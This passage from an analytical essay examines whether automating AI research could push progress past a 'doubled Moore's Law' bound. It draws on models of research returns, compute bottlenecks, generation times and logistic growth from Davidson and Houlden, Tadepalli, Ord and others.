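According to premise 3, hardware and software would improve no faster if AI systems took over the research. The premise would be wrong if AI added enough research labour to make progress jump to a higher rate. Each improvement could then add still more labour, so that the rate keeps rising. Whether it keeps rising depends on r, the returns to research.

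### The closed loop

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that their hardware never changes. Research capacity, R, then grows only when the software improves. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers, so R is proportional to software efficiency, A. Replacing R with A in the research equation gives:

dA/dt = k × A^λ × A^(1−β)

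Here k is a constant, λ measures how well researchers work in parallel, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of software = k × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is 1, growth stays exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

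For example, suppose β is 0.5 and software efficiency starts growing at the doubled Moore's Law rate of 152 percent a year. If r is 1.2, then λ is 0.6, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7 percent. If r is 0.8, each doubling lowers it by about 7 percent.

| Returns to research (r) | Time for a 1,000-fold gain | Doubling time by then | Yearly growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
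| 0.8 | 10.8 years | 18 months | 59% |
| 1 | 7.5 years | 9 months | 152% |
| 1.2 | 5.4 years | 4.5 months | about 530% |

If r is 1.2, growth exceeds the bound from the start, and efficiency would in theory become infinite in less than 11 years. But the acceleration is slow at first, since the growth rate doubles only after the software has improved a thousandfold.

An r of 0.8 seems to support premise 3, since growth slows. However, it slows only because the hardware never improves, and the bound allows hardware to double every 18 months. If hardware keeps improving and r is below 1, research capacity eventually settles at:

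growth rate of capacity = growth rate of hardware / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, capacity grows twice as fast as hardware, which is exactly the doubled Moore's Law bound. (Growth rates here are continuously compounded, so doubling the rate halves the doubling time.) When r is 0.8, capacity grows five times as fast as hardware and doubles every 3.6 months. Growth takes decades to reach that pace but exceeds the bound much sooner. If β is 0.5 and software also starts with a doubling time of 18 months, capacity doubles every 6.4 months after five years and every 4.8 months after ten. So feedback can push growth past the bound without an explosion, as long as r is above 0.5 and hardware keeps improving.

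Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which hardware is fixed and research is counted in papers. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

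### How large r is

Researchers estimate r from the period when humans did the research, by comparing how many times efficiency doubled with how many times research effort did. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which puts r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gives 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve large logic puzzles. After allowing for improvements that these figures miss, their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing, because the past gains came while human researchers could run more and larger experiments every year.

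In their later paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden adjust the image-recognition figure one step at a time.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure: efficiency of training image-recognition software | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
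| Researchers no longer get larger machines on which to try new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
| Returns fall further before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

They treat 1.2 as the median of a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a roughly 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at first.

The adjustments affect the estimate of r more than the data do. For example, the second row doubles r based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without that doubling, r would end at about 0.6 after the other adjustments. Progress would then slow down on fixed hardware, but it would still eventually break the bound if hardware kept improving.

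Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite slightly higher central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. In the earlier example, which also has an r of 1.2, a tenfold speedup takes almost ten years. r determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon also depends on β and on how fast the software is improving when AI takes over the research.

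In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the acceleration is even smaller than in that example. They assume that thinking and computing power for experiments matter equally, so each doubling of software takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. At that rate, software would have to improve a millionfold before its rate of improvement doubled. They also expect r to fall as software improves, so progress would begin to slow after a few orders of magnitude of improvement. Most of the speed in their median forecast therefore comes from the initial jump.

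### The jump when AI takes over

Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their version of the research equation, this 900-fold increase in research labour makes software progress only about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same computing power. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up by a further factor of 5.5, a larger gain because it causes no extra duplication.

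Surveys give similar estimates. Five AI researchers estimated that this many AI systems would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of 2 to 20, with an average of 5. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, software would have to improve about 10 times as fast to produce that average speedup. When the researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, their answers implied a factor of 28. Another estimate, based on researchers' guess that having a tenth of their usual computing power would slow them down by 40 percent, gives a factor of 21.

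Davidson and Houlden chose a lower range, from 2 to 32 with a median of 8. One reason for caution is that weaker AI systems will probably have found the easier improvements before full automation.

A speed-up of this size could exceed the bound without any further acceleration. If software efficiency improves 3x a year and the same work then happens eight times as fast, efficiency improves by 3^8, or about 6,600x, in a year, which is a doubling every four weeks. It would exceed the bound even if software was improving only at the Moore's Law rate before AI took over.

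| Speed-up | Yearly factor if software was improving 1.59x a year | Yearly factor if software was improving 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59x | 3x |
| 2 times | 2.52x | 9x |
| 4 times | 6.3x | 81x |
| 8 times | about 40x | about 6,600x |

A twofold speed-up, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, would be enough for software alone to reach the bound, and any improvement in hardware would then push the growth of capacity above it. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI progress there may already be about twice as fast as before, although people still direct the research.

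These yearly factors describe the pace just after AI takes over, which may not last a year. But growth can stay above the bound for a long time even while it slows. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software first doubles in one month and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If their series continues, the doubling time exceeds the bound's nine months only after almost two and a half years. By then software is 256 times as efficient as at the start, whereas the bound would have allowed a ninefold gain over the same period.

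Davidson and Houlden combine their estimates in a simulation that holds computing power constant. They find about a 60 percent chance that AI makes at least three years' worth of progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it makes at least ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold increase. Under the bound, effective compute could grow at most 2.52x in that year.

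### How much of this is guesswork

Critics of Davidson and Houlden's paper complained that its mathematics is far more elaborate than the evidence for its inputs justifies. Much of the estimate of the initial speed-up comes from guesses by five employees of AI companies, and the paper gives little support for its assumption about how much researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. One critic worried that most readers would skim the paper and assume from its formal presentation that the forecast was well supported.

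Davidson replied that the model itself takes only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several directions. Stating the assumptions exactly lets other people see what follows from them and substitute their own. But Davidson agreed that readers could easily overestimate the precision of the results, and added more warnings to the paper, which now acknowledges that "guesswork and subjective judgement" significantly influence its results.

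This is a good defence of writing down a model, but the 60 percent figure still mostly reflects what Davidson and Houlden believed about r and the initial speed-up. The case against the doubled Moore's Law bound needs only the much weaker assumption that 900 times as much research labour would make software improve more than about twice as fast. Someone who rejects that assumption has to argue that labour is not what limits progress.

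### How strong the loop is now

Another approach is to estimate the strength of the feedback while people are still doing much of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could already accelerate without any growth in computing power or human staff. They multiply three quantities:

- how strongly software efficiency responds to research effort
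- how strongly research effort responds to AI capability
- how strongly AI capability responds to software efficiency

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. In one analysis, which measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, this requires each additional point to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The same analysis gives a rough estimate of about 9 percent for the period since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the factor of about 4 needed for a self-sustaining acceleration.

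By this estimate, the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs to sustain growth on its own. That still undermines premise 3, because a weak loop amplifies growth that comes from elsewhere. If the loop kept its present strength while staff and computing power went on growing, software would eventually improve about 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI's help (1 / (1 − 0.6), the same calculation as for an r below 1).

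The estimate of 9 percent relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are often unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues find that the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. However, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, cautions that gains over a few generations of AI do not necessarily lead to sustained acceleration.

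### More tasks and cheaper work

Most models of feedback treat a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to a smaller number of strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

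Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. The slower of the two determines what happens in the long run, so both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but the project is still limited by how fast humans do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the amount of AI labour does not grow.

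Each kind of progress has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the computing power AI needs to reach the same performance is falling. The result is about 2.5x a year, which happens to be almost exactly twice the Moore's Law rate. Research staff grew about 2.4x a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second, both continuously compounded, gives an r of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

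For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. After adjusting for how much the remaining human tasks slow the rest, the returns are 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

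| Type of progress | Returns (main estimate) | 95% interval | Simulations with returns above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration, occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability that one will happen, since the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80 percent of the simulations.

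Better data on how fast efficiency grows would reduce the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs more than any other measurement would. Uncertainty about that growth rate accounts for 45 percent of the total. The four estimates of the rate range from about 9 percent a year, for improvements that work equally well on small and large models, to 3.2x a year, for the falling price of running freely downloadable models. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth had one.

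The bound could also fail in many of the simulations that don't produce an explosion. If hardware keeps improving at the Moore's Law rate and capability keeps up, efficiency returns only have to exceed 0.5 for the bound to fail, and 0.5 is near the bottom of Tadepalli's interval.

The model has two important gaps. It treats AI that does a task better than any human as merely more efficient, so it leaves out the possibility that superhuman judgment about what to study would open up new lines of research. It also leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments.

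### Tasks that only humans can do

Tadepalli's model also gives the most research that a laboratory could do if it had unlimited AI labour but still needed people for some tasks:

maximum capacity = number of human researchers / (human-only share of tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. If σ is 0, extra work can't make up for the shortfall at all, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 raises the maximum gain from tenfold to about 370-fold.

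According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. If AI could do exactly 26 percent of the tasks and contributed nothing to the rest, even unlimited AI labour would multiply capacity by only 1.35 to 2.2. The true limit is higher, because AI also helps people with the other 74 percent.

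A fixed set of human tasks therefore caps the total gain, so growth can continue only if that set keeps shrinking. For the cap to rise at twice the Moore's Law rate, the share of tasks that only humans can do must fall by about 30 percent a year if σ is 0.61, or 60 percent a year if σ is 0, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's main estimates imply that better software has been reducing this share by about 69 percent a year. If that continued, human tasks would not hold growth to twice the Moore's Law rate, even under Amdahl's law.

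But the trend may not continue. It comes from years when research staff more than doubled annually, and extending it means assuming that the tasks AI can't yet do are just longer versions of those it can. Choosing a research question, for example, may take a person only an afternoon but still be one of the last tasks AI masters.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how uneven automation could produce a temporary "growth spurt". If two steps in training a model each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, and further improvements to that step achieve almost nothing. During the spurt, progress could easily exceed the bound and look like the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run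 faster, and to help less with designing new kinds of model.

Rapid automation might overcome such bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which AI takes over both hardware and software research quickly enough to cause an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be or how much they will slow progress.

### Computing power for experiments

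A shortage of computing power for experiments is a more serious threat to the feedback loop, because it could persist after AI has taken over every task. An AI laboratory could still have enough chips to test only a small fraction of its good ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that whether feedback can raise the growth rate depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, careful thought can replace many experiments, and an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power eventually limits research no matter how much labour AI provides. Progress could then accelerate only if each improvement made the next one so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could also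 cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible.

To estimate the elasticity, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how much computing power each company used per employee as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by shifting most of their spending towards computing power, it is a good substitute for employees.

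Their two versions of this calculation gave opposite answers. When they measured computing power by the total number of operations, the elasticity was 2.58, which means labour and computing power could easily replace each other. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

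The estimates disagree because computing power became cheaper while full-scale experiments became more expensive. If the price of each operation halves while the largest models come to need ten times as many operations, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. The first version uses the price of computing power, which fell relative to wages, so the growing share suggests that companies were using computing to replace labour. The second uses the cost of full-scale experiments, which rose relative to wages, so the growing share suggests that companies could not do without them.

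The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. As a result, the number of full-scale experiments in their data changes little, which is a particular problem for the second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its models. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates of the elasticity could be wrong.

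If the second version is right, premise 3 is close to true. Once a laboratory had enough labour to make full use of its experiments, adding AI researchers would not speed up its progress. More efficient software might not help either. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but Whitfill and Wu point out that it also lets a company build larger models, so the number of experiments the company can run at the new full scale stays the same.

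Small experiments could relieve the bottleneck if their results carry over to large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training computation. AI researchers could also stop each experiment once it had answered its question. However, a one-time gain from smaller experiments would only raise the level at which the bottleneck begins. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will behave from small experiments.

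The evidence does not favour a perfect bottleneck. The researchers who guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them by 40 percent evidently thought labour could replace much of it. METR also found that Anthropic's progress had sped up without faster growth in training computation, though Anthropic may have had more computing power for experiments. Neither observation shows what would happen after a 900-fold increase in labour, when computing power would be far scarcer relative to researchers than at any company today.

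### A fast takeoff with slow-growing inputs

A forecaster can assume that research inputs grow well within the bound and still predict a fast takeoff. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long an agreement between rival countries to pause AI development could last. In its scenario without a pause, computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so what Gan calls research capacity doubles once a year, which is slower than the bound's nine-month doubling. Yet the takeoff, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, takes only 18 months.

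The difference comes from feedback, because the same research capacity produces faster progress as AI becomes more capable. By the end of the takeoff, that capacity is ten times as productive as at the start. The first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. With the same starting pace but no feedback, the takeoff would take about 30 months. With feedback but no growth in computing power, it would take about 32 months, and with neither, almost seven years.

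Gan took the 18-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the model's starting pace to match it, so the figure is not evidence that takeoff would be that fast. The tenfold rise in productivity is also an assumption.

In the model, whether growth exceeds the bound depends on what counts as capacity. Gan's research capacity grows 2.8-fold in 18 months, less than the fourfold growth the bound would allow. But premise 1 defines effective research capacity as hardware multiplied by software efficiency, so improvements in the AI researchers count towards it. Including the tenfold rise in productivity, capacity grows about 28-fold over the takeoff, or 9.3x a year.

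## How long one round of improvement takes

The feedback equations so far assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately, but developers have to train a better model or manufacture a better chip before it can help with the next improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. A minimum generation time could limit how fast a takeoff goes, for reasons unrelated to the history of chips.

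### Researchers who run on the chips they improve

Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and digital researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months and the fourth takes three. Any number of doublings would take less than four years in total.

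This is Ord's retelling of a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from slower progress, with the cost of computing halving every four years, and made the outcome depend on spending:

dc/dt = R × x

d(log x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting AI systems, and starts at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and A is set so that a community of constant size halves the cost of computing every four years. As computing gets cheaper, the same spending buys more AI researchers, who make computing cheaper still. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, c becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5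 years.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations eventually stop working. For the middle case, he predicted only that the community would grow at least 100-fold in about 11 years. That averages 52 percent a year, well below the doubled Moore's Law bound of 152 percent. But in his equations most of the growth comes late, and the community goes from 10 times its original size to 100 times in only about a year. A forecast can therefore stay within the bound on average over a decade and still far exceed it near the end.

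Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* explains why faster computers would speed up engineers who run on them much more than engineers who only use them. In the thought experiment about Intel's engineers, Yudkowsky guessed that giving them computers from ten years in the future would shorten the next doubling only from 18 months to about 17. A commenter objected that engineers rely on powerful computers to simulate new chips. Yudkowsky replied that they could link many older machines together at modest cost, but conceded that someone at Intel would know better.

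If the engineers were themselves software, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. Their successive doublings would take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, for a total of three years. Yudkowsky also imagines a case in which chips would otherwise stop improving from 2020 to 2030. Engineers who had run on their own chips since 2008 would be 256 times as fast when they reached the 2020 level, and would finish those ten years of work in two weeks.

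Yudkowsky called this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It requires robots, sensors and factories to speed up as much as the engineers do. If each doubling includes one month of manufacturing that nobody can shorten, the first three doublings take 18, 9.5 and 5.25 months, and every later one takes at least a month.

The roboticist Hans Moravec found that computer power doesn't have to rise exponentially with knowledge for such a model to reach infinity. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their power. If their power rises with the square of accumulated knowledge, growth still reaches infinity, but if it rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, calculated that the date when growth reaches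 infinity is 100 times as far away if the exponent in the growth equation is 1.01 as it is if the exponent is 2.

### What infinite growth requires

Improvement is continuous in Moravec's equations. Ord models it as a series of separate rounds, each with its own length and gain in capability.

If every round takes four months, only three rounds finish each year. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is finite on every date. This is true even if each round brings a far larger gain than the last, or if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

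Even if the time per round shrinks towards zero, infinitely many rounds may not fit into a finite period. If the first round takes a year, the second takes half a year, the third takes a third of a year and so on, about 12,000 rounds fit into ten years, but the total time grows without limit. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, they all finish within two years.

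If infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, adding the same amount in each round is enough for infinite growth. The gains can even shrink, as long as their total is still infinite.

Ord's theorem combines these results. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

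Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. Doing well on one condition can't make up for failing the other.

One of Ord's comparisons also shows how little we can infer about speed from the theorem. In the first process, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second ever reaches infinite capability, but it takes about a century, and the first is vastly more capable for almost all of that time.

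The theorem is a good reason to doubt models in which AI becomes infinitely capable by a certain date. Ord notes that even Ray Kurzweil, the best-known populariser of the word "singularity", doubted that we could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

### A minimum time per round

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that they reach a minimum, and that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. Growth then settles at a constant exponential rate:

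yearly factor = (gain per round)^(12 / months per round)

With a 1.5x gain, four-month rounds give 1.5^3, or about 3.4x a year. One-month rounds give 1.5^12, or about 130x.

| Gain per round | Yearly factor with 4-month rounds | Yearly factor with 1-month rounds | Round length that gives 2.52x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.3x | 3.1x | 1.2 months |
| 1.5x | 3.4x | 130x | 5.3 months |
| 2x | 8x | 4,096x | 9 months |

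Ord considers a steady gain per round quite plausible and describes how a takeoff might then unfold. At first, human researchers set the pace and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until capability approaches a ceiling.

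Suppose, for example, that the first round takes 12 months and each later round is 10 percent shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. If each round multiplies capability by 1.5, capability initially grows 50 percent a year, about the Moore's Law rate. After 5.7 years, growth exceeds twice the Moore's Law rate. After 9.2 years, rounds reach the one-month minimum and the growth rate levels off at 130x a year. By then, capability has risen about 17,000-fold. Without a minimum, capability would become infinite after ten years.

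The minimum does produce a speed limit in this example, but growth passes the doubled Moore's Law bound years before reaching it.

### When each round brings a larger gain

A minimum generation time does not limit the growth rate if the gain per round can keep rising. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after that. If each month is one round and the pattern continues, the measure rises about 310-fold in the first year and about 260,000-fold in the second, even though the rounds never get shorter.

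The reason is that generation time and doubling time are different quantities:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain per round)

Even if each round takes some minimum time, the doubling time can fall towards zero as the gain per round rises. The doubled Moore's Law bound is a claim about doubling times, so its defenders need to show that there is both a minimum time and a maximum gain per round.

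Whether the gain keeps rising depends on r, the returns to research. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study the feedback equation for AI that does all the research. In their example, r is about 1.39 and the initial doubling time is 4.5 months. If every improvement takes effect immediately, capability becomes infinite in less than 17 months. Any fixed delay before improvements take effect, however short, prevents this, but growth is still doubly exponential if r is above 1. In the long run, the total number of doublings since the start is multiplied by r in each delay period.

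Suppose r is 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median, and every round takes four months. If the first round brings a 1.5x gain and the number of doublings per round then rises by 20 percent each time, capability grows 4.4x in the first year, 13x in the second, 82x in the third and about 2,000x in the fourth. If r were 1, every round would bring the same 1.5x gain, and capability would grow 3.4x a year.

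*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives the same limit using a reproduction number, an idea borrowed from epidemiology. This number weighs how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity against how much harder further progress has become, and it plays the same role as r. If it is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow over successive development cycles. Adding researchers or computing power can speed up this growth, but the effects can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. For instance, with a reproduction number of 1.2 and four-month cycles, they can grow at most 1.73-fold a year.

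Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, so this limit applies to how fast the growth rate can rise. The growth rate itself can still pass any fixed level, including 152 percent a year.

A minimum time per round therefore supports an exponential cap only if r is at most 1, or falls to 1 before growth becomes very fast. By Davidson and Houlden's estimates, r will probably start above 1 and fall later.

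### How long rounds take today

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives rough figures for the delays in AI development. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Introducing new chip technology into factories takes months, and printing a useful stock of chips then takes many more. Building a new factory takes years. Ord gives a wider range, from seconds for an AI revising its own instructions and tools to decades for developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips.

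| Type of improvement | Time per round | How developers could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tools around a model | Seconds | Already very short |
| Further training of an existing model | Hours to months | Faster feedback and shorter tasks |
| Training a new leading model | About 3 months | More chips, better algorithms or smaller models |
| New chip technology | Many months | Designs that existing factories can make without refitting |
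| New chip factories | Years | Faster construction methods |
| A new kind of lithography | Decades | Faster research and engineering, to an unknown extent |

The three months for training are mostly a choice. According to a leak reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. With 200,000 of the later H100 chips, each about three times as fast, the same computation would take about four days if developers could spread the work perfectly across them. Developers have instead used extra chips mainly to train larger models.

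Epoch AI found that leading training runs had lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020 and would reach the longest worthwhile duration, about nine months, around 2027. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start training early, which leaves time for more computation, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. If technology improves at a continuously compounded rate g, a run of length L produces effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L is 1/g. With algorithms improving 3x a year and computing power per dollar improving 1.35x, Epoch AI estimates that the best length is 8.6 months.

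Training runs are long partly because progress is slow, so they would probably get shorter during a takeoff. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that algorithms would improve eight times as fast under full automation. At that rate, the same formula would give a run of about 40 days.

By one estimate, the need to retrain makes acceleration take only about 20 percent longer, though it could still delay a takeoff considerably. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, bases this estimate on the fact that a developer who doubles training efficiency can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. In Davidson's median case, software efficiency has to double five times before software research becomes twice as fast. One more doubling, spent on shorter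 training, halves the length of the whole cycle, so acceleration takes six doublings instead of five.

That estimate assumes that training gets shorter gradually as AI takes over the research. Davidson also modelled a case where AI takes over the research suddenly and then improves software about ten times as fast as people did in early 2025.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | Time to infinity without retraining | With training runs of 100 days at the start | With training runs of 30 days at the start |
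|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The model sets no minimum on training time, so the comparison is more useful than the dates. Starting with 100-day training runs makes the takeoff about three times as long, a much larger delay than the 20 percent in the gradual case.

The model also leaves out improvements that don't require a new model, and some of these have very short rounds. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said in 2026 that it used reinforcement learning on real users' work to produce a new version of its Composer model every five hours. But such rounds may get longer as AI takes on longer tasks. The blogger Goedecke explains that a model learning by reinforcement has to attempt a task before anyone can grade the result, so harder tasks should slow training. Goedecke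 adds that progress does not seem to have slowed much so far.

Short rounds don't guarantee fast progress overall. Ord expects an AI that only redesigns the tools around a fixed model to run out of improvements quickly. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects developers to start with the improvements that have the shortest delays and turn to slower ones as the first run out. The typical round could therefore get longer during a takeoff, even if each kind of round got shorter. But software developers don't have to wait for the slower rounds, because they could train several new models on existing chips while manufacturers produced the next generation.

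### Where a time limit would put the cap

None of these durations suggests a cap at twice the Moore's Law rate. That rate, a doubling every nine months, equals a gain of 26 percent per three-month round. Training efficiency has recently been improving about 3x a year, or 32 percent every three months, not counting better chips. Anyone defending the bound on this basis would have to show that a full round takes longer than three months or that the gains will shrink.

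The doubling time for chips could have a nine-month minimum if manufacturing and testing took up half of each 18-month doubling and no amount of intelligence could shorten them. But the figure of one half is arbitrary, and the limit would apply only to hardware. Better software would make effective compute grow faster than this limit allows.

Forethought estimates, very roughly, that the theoretical maximum is about 100 times the recent pace, with effective training compute doubling about every day, though technical or human bottlenecks could keep the actual maximum lower. That doubling time is about 270 times shorter than the bound's nine months. The fact that each round must take some time therefore only weakly limits how fast AI can improve itself.

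Better data could make the limit more precise. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for training new models and for reinforcement learning. The companies would also have to report how much each round improved their AI's ability to do research, because a growth rate can't be calculated from generation times alone.

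## The S-curve objection

No quantity can grow by a constant percentage forever. At twice the Moore's Law rate, a quantity would increase by a factor of about 10^40 in a century. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they reach the edge. Other exponential growth in nature and technology has also levelled off, or will have to, because it depends on something finite. Critics of fast-takeoff forecasts conclude that nobody can predict the future of AI by extending its current growth rate.

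People who raise the S-curve objection are right that the growth must end, but their argument doesn't show when. It is also an objection to using the bound as a forecast, not to the bound itself.

### The logistic curve

The standard model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician P. F. Verhulst devised in the nineteenth century to describe populations:

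dA/dt = g × A × (1 − A/K)

A is the current level, K is the ceiling and g is the growth constant. While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The result is an S-curve, which is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling.

The percentage growth rate depends on g × (1 − A/K), so it is highest at the start and falls from then on. An early growth rate therefore always overestimates later ones. If A₀ is the starting level, the time to reach half the ceiling is:

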